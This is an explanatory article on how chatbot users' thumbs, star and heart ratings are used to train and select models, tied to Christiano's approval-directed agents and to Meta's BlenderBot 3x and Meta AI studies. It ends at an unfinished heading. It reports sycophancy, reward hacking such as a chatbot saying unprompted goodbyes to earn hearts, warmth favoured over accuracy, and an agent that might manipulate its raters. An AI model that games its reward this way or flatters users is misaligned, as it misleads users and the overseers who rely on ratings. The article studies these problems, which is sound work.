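# Users' Thumbs-Up and Thumbs-Down Ratings as Sampled Approval in Deployed Chatbots

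## How a user's rating reaches a chatbot's training

ChatGPT, Claude and many other chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath their replies. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT why her bread did not rise and reads in the reply that her yeast was too old. She finds the answer clear and friendly and presses thumbs-up. She has not baked again, so she cannot yet know whether the yeast was the problem, but OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT, now has a record of the conversation with that reply marked positive.

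A thumbs-up is a volunteered rating, given by a user who chose to rate the reply rather than one picked at random and asked. It also expresses approval, a person's positive judgement of something an AI system did or said. Only a small share of users press either button, but some companies still train their assistants on these ratings by predicting what users would have said about the unrated replies. This resembles a proposal from AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want. In the 2010s, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an agent that does whatever it predicts a person would approve of and only occasionally asks that person. Chatbots in daily use offer some rough evidence about how well approval works as a guide.

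### Four uses of a thumbs-up

A chatbot starts out as a base model trained on large amounts of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the two stages that follow. During supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model prompts with ideal responses written by people or existing models, and adjust it to produce similar responses. During reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses. Developers score these with one or more reward signals, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

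The baker's thumbs-up cannot serve as such a score directly, because the model in training keeps writing new replies that no user has seen. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate any reply (Anthropic, the company behind Claude, calls it a preference model). The first use of users' ratings is as training data for this second model. In the simplest version, developers feed it many rated conversations and adjust it until its output approximates the probability that a given reply would get a thumbs-up. It can then score replies that nobody has rated.

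Developers rely on human judgments because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people can tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one. Most of the data for reward models still comes from paid workers, who usually compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. Lambert says a small contract for such data runs about six weeks and costs around $500,000.

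Thumbs cost the company almost nothing, but each one contains less information. The baker saw one reply with no alternative beside it, so her rating mixes the quality of the answer with her mood, her standards and the difficulty of her question. She had also written the prompt. Lambert mentions an open question, which he traces to the researcher John Schulman, about whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the reply. The worry is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A company that pays its raters can give the two roles to different people, but a user who gives a thumb has normally written the prompt too.

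Once the reward model exists, its predictions can serve as a reward signal in reinforcement learning, which is the second use. (There is a shortcut: methods such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization train the chatbot on single positive and negative marks without a separate reward model.) The thumbs signal seldom works alone. OpenAI lists several things it wants its signals to capture, among them whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its Model Spec (its published account of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. Developers have to combine these somehow. In the simplest case they add them up, each with its own weight:

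R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r₁ to rₙ are a reply's scores on the separate signals, w₁ to wₙ are the weights the developers choose, and R is the total that training increases.

A made-up example shows how the weights can change which of two replies to the bread question training favours. Reply A lists several possible causes and asks about the flour and the water temperature. Reply B confidently names the yeast and compliments the user on her dedication. An accuracy signal gives A 0.9 and B 0.7, while a thumbs signal gives A 0.5 and B 0.9. With a weight of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on thumbs, A totals 0.82 and B 0.74, so training favours A. With equal weights, A totals 0.70 and B 0.80, so training favours B. B has the higher total whenever thumbs carry more than a third of the weight. OpenAI gave a similar shift towards thumbs ratings as part of its explanation for a sycophantic ChatGPT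 update that it withdrew in April 2025.

The third use is in A/B tests, which leave the model's training alone, at least on the face of it. A company randomly gives users one of two or more versions and compares how the users behave. OpenAI runs such tests with a small number of users before a launch, and looks at thumbs, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. Whether a company feeds ratings into training or only uses them to compare models depends on the product, according to Lambert. The distinction probably matters less than it seems, because if a company keeps launching whichever candidate earns more thumbs-up, its models will drift towards what earns thumbs-up even if no reward model is ever trained on the ratings. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model, in about a year, so there were several rounds of selection.

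Finally, a rating can point staff to a fault. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and staff can open the conversation to find out what. At Google, specially trained teams review the feedback that users of its Gemini chatbot submit, together with the surrounding chats. An uninformed rating does the least harm here, because it only selects the conversation, and a person with more time judges it. This works better for complaints than for praise. If the baker's yeast was in fact fine, her thumbs-up gives staff no reason to check the conversation.

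### The approval-directed agent

Christiano's proposal concerns an agent, whom he calls Arthur, and a human overseer, whom he calls Hugh. For each action open to him, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it "if he considered it at length", and then takes the action with the highest estimate. In symbols:

a* = argmaxₐ E[rating Hugh would give a after long consideration]

The expression E[…] stands for Arthur's expected value, since he can rarely be sure what Hugh would say. Christiano imagines that Arthur has a question-answering system. For every possible action, Arthur asks it how good Hugh would say the action is, on a scale from 0 to 1, if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Hugh's rating would express considered approval, the judgment a person reaches after thinking at length with the relevant facts, whereas the baker spent perhaps a second on her rating.

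Christiano offered this as an alternative to building agents that pursue a goal. A goal has to be right in advance, even for situations nobody foresaw, whereas an approval-directed agent in an unforeseen situation does what its overseer would favour at that point. Developers could begin with simple agents and simple overseers and strengthen both together. Christiano also expected mistakes in the set-up to do limited damage. However, the approach limits performance, because Arthur, the agent, only does what looks good to both himself and Hugh, the overseer. In chess, he plays the moves Hugh thinks are strong, which may not be the strongest available.

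A rating on a scale from 0 to 1 can show that one action is only slightly worse than another, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down cannot. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a safe detour 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead rated the detour at, say, 0.995 whatever the state of the bridge, to reflect how little harm a detour does compared with a collapse, Arthur would take it.

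Another attraction concerns honesty. The post *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) takes the argument from a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski. An agent that tries to get high ratings has a reason to manipulate or deceive the person who gives them. An approval-directed agent instead submits each plan to its overseer's present judgement, and the overseer would give a low score to a plan to brainwash him.

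Hugh cannot evaluate every plan himself, however. According to the same post, a person going about the day considers several plans per second, or millions a year, and a useful amount of work by advanced AI would require billions or trillions of evaluations. Chatbots have the same problem with whole replies. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025. If each of them had received one reply a week, and someone had spent two hours evaluating each reply, the work would have taken a billion hours a week, or 25 million people working full time. A learned substitute for the overseer therefore has to supply nearly all of the ratings. The obvious danger is that the substitute's ratings will differ from the overseer's, and the agent will find actions that the substitute rates highly but the overseer would not approve of. This is a form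 of reward hacking, which means raising the reward signal in ways that do not serve what the signal was meant to measure.

Christiano gives a small example of how such prediction might work. He had written a function that used a crude rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labelled some cases with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his labels. The model would then pick a method when it could, and otherwise he would supply another label. In a more general version, which runs in a loop, Arthur takes the action with the highest predicted approval, Hugh may rate that action or any other, and Arthur updates his predictions with any ratings Hugh enters.

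This is sampled approval, in which a person's approval is collected on only some of a system's actions and predicted for the rest. Chatbot companies that train on thumbs do something similar, with the reply as the action, the user in Hugh's place and the reward model as the predictor. The chatbot usually does not look up a predicted rating before it answers, because training has already shaped its behaviour to fit the predictions. Paid comparisons are also sampled approval, and they are closer to Christiano's idea in one respect, because a company can give paid raters instructions and time. But paid raters tend to judge conversations that exist only to be rated. Thumbs come from the people the system is serving, about things it has just done for them, and hundreds of millions of people can give them. They are probably the closest thing to the proposal in mass use.

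### What the companies' policies allow

The four large companies with the most relevant chatbots all reserve the right to use ratings to improve their AI, though their terms differ somewhat.

Users of OpenAI's consumer products can opt out of training, but if they then rate a reply, the company may train on the entire conversation, according to its article *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in. The article does not state how long OpenAI keeps rated conversations.

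When a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, according to its page *Is my data used for model training?* Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback, and may then use it for research, for analysis of its services and for training. It also promises not to combine feedback with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy but limits the quality of the ratings. If a baker gives a thumbs-up to advice to use fresh yeast, then reports in a new chat the next week that it made no difference, Anthropic could not, on these terms, connect that report to her earlier rating.

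Google's rules depend on a setting called Keep Activity. When it is on, Google saves feedback as part of the user's activity, which it uses to improve its services, including by training generative AI models. When it is off, under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, a user who submits feedback also sends Google the last 24 hours of chats as context. Google uses this material to develop its machine-learning technologies, and it keeps reviewed feedback and the associated conversations for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

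Meta is the least specific. Its *Privacy Policy*, in force since December 2025, allows the company to develop its AI with people's "interactions with AI at Meta". Naidu (2025) counts feedback given to the AI among these interactions (*Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, an analysis for the Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes in platforms' terms). For chats with businesses, Meta says explicitly that it may use customers' feedback to improve its AI. It keeps information for as long as it needs it, which it decides case by case.

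The policies describe nearly all of this with the word "may". They set out what a company is permitted to do with a rating, so a user who read all four would still not know whether hers had any effect on a model. Evidence of that has to come from companies' disclosures about particular systems and from experiments. OpenAI, for instance, has said that it trains its models with thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, but such a general statement leaves out most of what one would want to know.

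Five questions help in comparing the evidence. The first is who rates, since people who press the buttons may differ from those who don't. The second is how often they rate, which affects how much the company has to predict. The third is what the rater could know at the time. The baker could judge the tone of her answer but not its truth, while a programmer can run a suggested piece of code before accepting it. The fourth is whether the rating enters through a reward model, the reward signal, an A/B test or a reviewer's queue. The fifth is what changes in the model anyone has measured as a result.

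## BlenderBot 3x: filling in the missing ratings with a predictor

BlenderBot 3 was a research chatbot that Meta put on a public website in August 2022. Meta collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies, retrained it, and presented the result as BlenderBot 3x in 2023. Both models are far weaker than current chatbots, but they are still worth studying because Meta released the data and tested the steps of its method separately. We can therefore ask how much of the improvement came from users' ratings and how much from the model that predicted the missing ones.

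The website was open to adults in the United States who agreed that Meta could release their conversations for research. Each message from the bot came with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, as Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe in *BlenderBot 3*. A thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons, such as "off topic", "nonsensical / incorrect" and "rude / inappropriate". The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

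Between 5 August and 17 November 2022, the bot wrote about 2.8 million replies in 228,000 conversations that users agreed to share, according to Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. Users gave a thumbs-up to 2.3% of the replies and a thumbs-down to 2.2%, which left more than 95% unrated. Only 31% of users gave any thumbs at all. (This is still a lot compared with Meta's later assistant, Meta AI, where about one reply in a thousand got the reaction that Meta trained on.)

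To check users' ratings, Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of replies as good or bad, taking the majority vote of three workers for each reply. The workers called 82.5% of the unrated replies good, and 89.7% of those with a thumbs-up, so a thumbs-up made only a small difference to the chance that a stranger would also like the reply. A thumbs-down was more informative but far from decisive. The workers called 38% of the replies that users had marked down as "off topic" good, and 53% of those marked down as "nonsensical". Some of these disagreements may be the workers' mistakes, since the user knows what she meant to ask and a stranger has to guess.

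### From thumbs to a retrained model

Xu and colleagues first built a reward model by training a language model with 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to classify a reply as good or bad, given the conversation so far. They trained versions on different data and tested each on replies that all three crowdworkers had labeled the same way. The version trained only on users' thumbs matched the crowdworkers' verdict 80.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the version trained on the crowdworkers' own labels and 89.2% for the version trained on both.

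The thumbs were cheap, but around 80,000 of them gave slightly lower accuracy than about 1,900 paid crowdworker labels, which reached 82.5% on their own. Once the team had some 19,000 paid labels, adding the thumbs made almost no difference. The comparison somewhat favours the paid labels because crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers for the test. A reward model that predicted users' ratings perfectly would be marked wrong wherever users and crowdworkers disagreed.

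In the second step, the reward model labelled the replies that users had left unrated. It could also replace users' own ratings, which might correct careless ratings but also introduce errors into accurate ones. Because every reply now had a label, the set of examples to avoid grew from a few tens of thousands of thumbs-down to a much larger number.

The third step was to train the chatbot on these labels. A chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each point it scores every possible next token, and a higher score means a higher probability. For replies labelled good, the team used ordinary language-model training, which raises the probability of each token in the reply. For replies labelled bad, they used the Cringe loss, which Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *The CRINGE Loss*.

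The Cringe loss goes through a bad reply token by token. At each point it takes the chatbot's highest-scoring alternatives to the token in the bad reply and draws one of them at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often. It then compares the two scores:

loss = log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

Here s⁻ is the score of the token in the bad reply and s⁺ is the score of the alternative. Training reduces the loss, so it pushes s⁻ down and s⁺ up. Suppose a bad reply attributes a failed loaf to the "oven", which has a score of 3, and the alternative drawn is "yeast", with a score of 2. "Oven" is then about 2.7 times as likely as "yeast", and the loss is 1.31. If training moves the scores to 1 for "oven" and 3 for "yeast", "oven" becomes about a seventh as likely as "yeast", and the loss falls to 0.13. The push weakens as s⁺ rises further above s⁻, so training has less effect on a token that the chatbot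 has already learned to avoid.

An older method, unlikelihood training, also lowers the probability of the bad token, but the Cringe loss singles out a replacement as well. Nobody checks that the replacement is better, and it is only another token the chatbot was likely to write. The Cringe loss also penalises every token of a bad reply, including the harmless ones. Xu and colleagues ran into a related problem when they tried it on unsafe replies. The chatbot too often became incoherent, probably because it had learned what to avoid in a sensitive conversation but not what to write instead. It did better when they also trained it on examples of politely changing the subject.

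Finally, the team could repeat the process. The retrained chatbot wrote new replies, which no user had rated, and the reward model labelled them for use as further training examples.

### What the thumbs contributed

Xu and colleagues compared versions of this recipe on a smaller BlenderBot 3 with 3 billion parameters, using two automatic measures of quality. One was the share of the chatbot's replies that the reward model classified as good. The other was the overlap in wording between the chatbot's replies and reference answers written by members of the research lab, scored from 0 to 100.

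| Training data added | Reward model says "good" | Overlap with lab's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| All the bot's past replies, good or bad | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Users' own thumbs only | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Labels from a reward model trained on thumbs alone | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Labels from a reward model also trained on crowdworkers' labels | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| The same, with a second round | 94.5% | 17.8 |

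Users' thumbs by themselves raised the first measure by less than two points and lowered the second. They helped much more once a reward model had used them to predict ratings for the unrated replies. This seems to be good news for sampled approval, since a predictor trained on a few per cent of the replies was more useful than the ratings it had learned from.

However, the scores in the first column came from a reward model, and in the last two rows that same model had also supplied the training labels. Reward hacking would therefore have counted as improvement. The gains are much smaller on the overlap measure, which doesn't have this problem. Training with labels based on thumbs alone gained 0.3 points over the original chatbot, and the second round added another 0.3. The measure is crude, though, because a good reply may share few words with the lab's answer.

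The stronger evidence comes from crowdworkers, who judged the full-size chatbot's replies in 213 conversations as the team applied the method for three rounds. They rated 85.3% of the original chatbot's replies good, then 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after successive rounds. The method therefore improved the replies by crowdworkers' standards, although crowdworkers had also labelled much of the reward model's training data. Their list of faults had no separate entry for false statements, so replies they rated good may not have been accurate.

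These gains are also hard to credit to thumbs alone. The full-size version relied on the reward model that had also learned from crowdworkers' labels, and the team made other changes along the way. They looked at errors from the first round and found that the reward model was missing some bad replies, such as those with repeated phrases or poor punctuation. They added hand-written rules to catch these, and from then on used only labels of which the reward model was more than 80% confident. Inspecting the errors in this way may have contributed a good deal to the gains.

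Users of the public website seemed to agree with the crowdworkers. They gave a thumbs-up to 3.5% of the new chatbot's replies, compared with 2.1% for the old one, and a thumbs-down to 1.4%, compared with 1.6%. The positivity rate (thumbs-up as a share of all thumbs) rose from about 57% to 71%. The test covered only 957 conversations, probably with about 500 thumbs. Users also rated a larger share of the new chatbot's replies, so some of the increase could reflect a change in rating propensity, the probability that a user with a given opinion of a reply will rate it.

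### Hostile and careless raters

Many visitors came to provoke the bot. Xu and colleagues classed about a quarter of conversations as adversarial, meaning that a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages. Crowdworkers found 23% of the users' messages in these conversations inappropriate. Publicity probably contributed, because a small trial before the launch had attracted much less of this behaviour. Yet people who insult a chatbot may still rate it honestly. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers called 81% of the replies with a thumbs-up good, compared with 92% in other conversations.

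To remove unreliable raters, the team used a method from *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022). They split the ratings into several parts and predicted the ratings in each part with a model trained on the others. If too many of a user's ratings disagreed with the predictions, they dropped all of that user's ratings. This raised the accuracy of the reward model trained on thumbs ratings from 80.7% to 82.0%. For the full-size chatbot, they also discarded replies labelled good if the user had written unsafe messages in the conversation.

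Ju and colleagues had tested such filters on a simpler task, in which simulated users label messages as safe or unsafe. When every user was honest, the trained classifier made errors on 4% of test messages. When half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, the error rate rose to 31%. Removing the worst users, and then the suspicious labels from everyone else, cut it to 12%. With careless users who often labelled at random, the same filter cut the error rate from 16% to 8%.

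Filtering failed against "gaslight trolls", who submit only unsafe messages in disguised wording and label them all safe. It increased the error rate from 21% to 28%. There were no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the model had little basis for detecting the wrong labels.

This kind of filter treats people who often disagree with the prediction as unreliable. That is reasonable for trolls, but an expert who keeps giving a thumbs-down to confident errors that most users like would also often disagree with it. The developer also has to know which ratings came from the same person, which would be harder under Anthropic's practice of removing the link to a user's ID before using feedback.

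### Learning from what users do next

A user's next message can also show what they thought of a reply. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to fill in missing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Including the next message in its input raised its accuracy from about 75% to 95% on conversations in which crowdworkers had explained what was wrong with each bad reply. The gain was smaller on real BlenderBot 3 conversations, presumably because ordinary users often don't bother to complain.

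Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, went further and ignored the thumbs. They used 3.1 million BlenderBot 3 replies and tried several signs of a good reply. One was that the user wrote back at all. Another was that the next message had at least 20 words, a rough measure of the user's effort. Others were that software detected positive sentiment or joy in a next message of at least five words. For each sign, they trained a classifier to predict it from the conversation and the reply. They did not retrain the chatbot. It wrote 20 candidate replies, and they chose the one the classifier scored highest.

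Crowdworkers compared the results with the original chatbot's replies, while a language model checked them for undesirable traits. Selecting for long answers from the user did best with the crowdworkers, who preferred the new reply to the original 12 percentage points more often than the reverse. But the share of unfriendly replies rose from 9% to 12.5%. Selecting for any answer, regardless of length, gave no improvement and raised the share of controversial replies from 17% to 24.5%. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chosen replies may have provoked users into responding, and an angry user may write a long message.

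Selecting for joy worked better. Crowdworkers preferred those replies by 9.5 points, controversial replies fell by half, and unfriendly ones fell to 6%. But a chatbot that avoids anything upsetting may also avoid discussing injustice or a user's bad day.

Chai Research, which runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, had a more commercial aim. It calls its "north star" retention, which it defines as the share of new users who send a message on day 30. It also gives a good reason for looking beyond ratings, which is that users gave star ratings to 1% of some 70 million replies a day but pressed the button for a different reply on about 20%.

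Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained reward models on these signs of engagement and used them to choose among candidate replies. They followed groups of new users for 30 days. A reward model that predicted whether the user would continue the conversation raised retention by 12% over a chatbot without one. A model that predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another raised it by 25%, and predicting both raised it by 30%. These gains are relative, so if 10% of users would otherwise have stayed, a 30% increase means 13% did.

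A request for another reply is the closest of these signals to a thumbs-down, because the user has read a particular reply and rejected it. In role-play, though, the user may only be curious about what else the character could say. Continuing the conversation is less closely related to approval, and it predicted even retention poorly. The reward model trained on this signal lengthened conversations by 24%, compared with 4% for the model trained on rejected replies, but the first model retained fewer users.

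Star ratings, the most direct expression of approval in the data, were less useful for Chai's purposes. Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. Training a reward model to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only about 1%, which is within the margin of error. Training it to predict whether a reply would get at least three stars lengthened them by 10%, so the ratings seem to have been more useful for avoiding bad replies than for finding the best ones. Irvine and colleagues treat long conversations and returning users as signs that people enjoy the product. They may well be, but users can also return out of habit or loneliness, and the experiments did not measure whether users were glad of the time they spent.

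## Meta AI: training on a reaction given to one reply in a thousand

Two years after BlenderBot 3x, Meta published a study of a similar idea on Meta AI, its general-purpose assistant. This time the rating was a heart emoji, which users give to about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict hearts, trained chatbots with its predictions as a reward signal, and tested those chatbots on the public. The paper is the fullest public account of training a widely used chatbot on its users' reactions, and the researchers are fairly open about what went wrong.

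### Why a heart

A user gives a heart by pressing and holding a reply and selecting the emoji. Meta AI also collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. They used retention as a proxy for long-term satisfaction, and counted new users as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after first using Meta AI.

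They then estimated how the odds of staying varied with a user's reactions on the first day, controlling for the number of prompts sent and images generated. Users whose heart ratio (presumably the share of replies that got a heart) was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. If 40% of users would otherwise stay, 8% higher odds means about 42% do.

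This evidence modestly supports preferring hearts to thumbs. Han and colleagues give no margin of error for the difference between 8% and 5%, and thumbs-down were almost as closely related to leaving as hearts were to staying. A difference of ten percentage points is also 100 times the average, which is a tenth of one point. People who already like Meta AI may both give hearts and come back, in which case a chatbot that earns more hearts would not necessarily keep more users.

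Han and colleagues also read replies that had received hearts and found that many were encouraging in tone, which supported using hearts as a training signal. Hearts were most common where people were bonding with the AI, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing. Users often gave them to end a conversation warmly, a habit that later caused problems.

### Predicting a rare reaction

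The reward model, which Han and colleagues call P[Love], learned from a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the reply, and a label of 1 if the reply had received a heart and 0 if it had not. A reply was therefore labeled 0 whether the user hated it or thought it was excellent but didn't give it a heart.

Meta is used to predicting rare taps because its advertising business depends on predicting clicks, as *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) explains. A random sample of a million replies would have included only about 1,000 with hearts, which is few examples to learn from. Han and colleagues raised the proportion of replies with hearts to 10%, so the dataset had 100,000 with hearts and 900,000 without.

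This changes the meaning of the model's output. Suppose they kept every heart and thinned out the other replies at random. At one heart per thousand replies, 100,000 hearts come from about 100 million replies, of which 99.9 million have no heart. Keeping 900,000 of those means keeping one in 111. Hearts are then 111 times as common, relative to other replies, as they are in real use, and to correct for this we have to divide the odds:

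true odds = model's odds ÷ 111

An output of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1. Dividing by 111 gives odds of 1 to 111, or a true probability of about 0.9% that the reply gets a heart. An output of 0.1 corresponds to 0.1%, the average rate, and an output of 0.9 to about 7.5%.

The correction doesn't change which of two replies has the higher score, so developers can ignore it when they only want the best of several replies. It can matter when they compare average scores. If one chatbot's replies to two prompts both score 0.5, and another's score 0.9 and 0.05, the first has the higher average, but the second should get about four times as many hearts.

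Han and colleagues tested P[Love] on 5,000 conversations from after the training period. It would score a random reply with a heart higher than a random reply without one about 85% of the time. But the two replies usually come from different conversations, so the model could do well by detecting situations in which people give hearts, such as when the user has just said thank you. Training a chatbot requires a model that can pick out the better of several replies to the same prompt.

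They checked this with a public dataset from Anthropic, in which people had compared two replies to each prompt. They kept one reply from each pair at random and labelled it according to whether it had won. A reward model trained on these single replies was only 3% less accurate at picking winners than one trained on full pairs. This is only partly reassuring, because the random selection meant that the prompt gave almost no clue to the label. In Meta AI's data the conversation probably gives a strong clue, which makes it harder for a model to learn what the reply itself contributed.

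### Three versions of the chatbot

The team started from a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters that could already follow instructions. For each training prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies, a reward model scored them, and the team trained the chatbot to favour the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. The team used P[Love] with two other reward models. One predicted which replies paid annotators would find more helpful, and the other penalised unsafe replies.

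All three versions weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. Each reward model also had its own set of prompts. In the weighted sum described earlier, every reply is scored on every signal, but here training could favor a reply to a heart prompt purely because P[Love] scored it highly, however unhelpful it was.

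Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

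Hearts rose by 9.7%, or about 97 per million prompts, with the moderate version (95% confidence interval 7 to 187) and by 28%, or about 280 per million, with the aggressive one (95% confidence interval 187 to 374).

Han and colleagues calculated these intervals as though every prompt were an independent trial. But Meta assigned users rather than prompts to versions, and the same user can send many prompts. Some people give hearts often and most never do, so a few frequent givers in one group can shift its total. Bakshy and Eckles, then working at Facebook (now Meta), warn in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data* (2013) that ignoring this kind of repetition makes intervals too narrow.

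The moderate version's result could easily stop being statistically significant after a correction. Its interval would include zero if the variance of the estimate were about 17% larger. For example, if every user sent ten prompts, this would happen if people who had given one heart also gave hearts to around 2% of the other replies they received. A rate that high seems quite likely. The aggressive version's result is much safer, since the variance would have to be about nine times as large for its interval to include zero.

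The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, and a separate sentiment classifier rated them as more positive. Their length changed by no more than 2%, so users were not simply rewarding longer answers.

### What got worse

The helpfulness score fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Han and colleagues trained the helpfulness model with a standard method, which implies that an annotator would prefer the higher-scoring of two replies with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the gap between their scores. The aggressive version's average score was 0.25 below the baseline's. For a single pair of replies, a gap of that size implies that annotators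 would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. The moderate version's gap of 0.07 implies about 52%.

Helpfulness declined even though Han and colleagues had found that it was generally positively correlated with love. They attribute the decline to a limit on how much training can be done, since training more on hearts leaves less for everything else. The correlation may also hold for ordinary replies but not for the unusually warm ones that this training selects.

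Safety also got slightly worse. On a set of safety prompts, the share of replies that broke the rules rose from 11.4% to 12.8% in the moderate version and 12.7% in the aggressive one, so the increase did not grow with the weight on hearts. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when the chatbot is right to refuse, so P[Love] tended to score valid refusals poorly. The team tried to filter such cases out of the training data, but this helped only a little, and they relied on the safety reward model instead. At these weights, the safety reward model did not fully offset the effect of the hearts.

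Both versions trained on hearts ended their replies with a question about half as often as the baseline. Some of the missing questions, such as routine offers of further help, probably mattered little. But a chatbot that asks fewer questions may learn less about what the user needs. In one example, a user mentioned having a bad day. The baseline asked what was on the user's mind, while a version trained on hearts reassured the user that tough times pass and listed resources.

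### Learning to say goodbye

Oddly, the chatbot started saying goodbye to people who were not leaving. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of the baseline's replies, 2.0% of the moderate version's and 2.8% of the aggressive version's. In one conversation, a user repeatedly typed gibberish, and the aggressive version answered each message with a farewell and an assurance that it would be there if needed, then said goodbye again when the user typed "ok".

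The cause is that users are more likely to give a heart when a conversation is ending. For example, a user gets what she wanted and says thank you, the chatbot wishes her a good day, and she gives that last message a heart. She may be rewarding the whole conversation, but the heart is attached to the farewell. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart, and P[Love] learned this correlation. When the chatbot then wrote four replies to an unclear message and one of them was a goodbye, the goodbye could score highest. Training therefore made farewells more likely, even in conversations that had barely begun.

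Han and colleagues rightly call this reward hacking. They report no visible reward hacking in the moderate version because it did not repeatedly say goodbye. This seems generous, since that version used the word nearly three times as often as the baseline, and in one of their own examples it answers a greeting by telling the user that it was nice chatting.

Still, goodbyes can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. The aggressive version used "bye" in about 21,000 more replies per million than the baseline. If each of these was twice as likely as an average reply to get a heart, they would account for roughly 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone, so banning the word "bye" would have removed the most embarrassing symptom but left nearly all of the increase in hearts.

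A change of tone is also harder to monitor than how often a chatbot says "bye", which anyone can count. To find out what else had changed, the team had to rely on the sentiment classifier and on reading examples, which they say is neither scalable nor sensitive to finer differences. With most reward signals, researchers decide what to reward and write guidelines for annotators, but here users decided, and the researchers had to work out afterwards what users had rewarded. For the goodbyes, the team suggests rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

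### Warm replies and true ones

Some hearts went to factual answers that users seemed to think were correct, so the reactions contained some information about accuracy, or at least apparent accuracy. Yet Han and colleagues found that P[Love] was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, though they did not quantify how poor. They concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

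One possible reason is that people who ask a question usually don't know the answer, so a confident mistake can earn the same heart as a correct reply. Factual answers may also have made up too small a share of the hearts. The reward model, P[Love], has 8 billion parameters, compared with the chatbot's 70 billion, so it may have lacked the knowledge to check many of the chatbot's claims. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, which would call for different remedies. A larger reward model could help with the last problem, but it wouldn't stop users from rewarding mistakes they don't recognize.

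Prediction can also lose information that users did supply. Imagine users who care more about accuracy than warmth. For every thousand replies of each type, they give 4 hearts to warm, correct replies, 3 to plain, correct ones, 2 to warm, wrong ones, and 1 to plain, wrong ones. Suppose that half of all replies are correct and the reward model cannot distinguish them from the wrong ones. It will predict 3 hearts per thousand for warm replies and 2 for plain ones. It therefore scores a warm, wrong answer above a plain, correct one, although users give the correct one more hearts.

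In this example, training on the predictions makes the chatbot warmer but no more accurate, even though accuracy mattered more to the people giving the hearts. We don't know whether this happened to Meta AI, because Han and colleagues give no figures for the factual accuracy of their three versions. The helpfulness reward model presumably gives correct answers somewhat higher scores, but its scores fell.

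### Predicting hearts accurately

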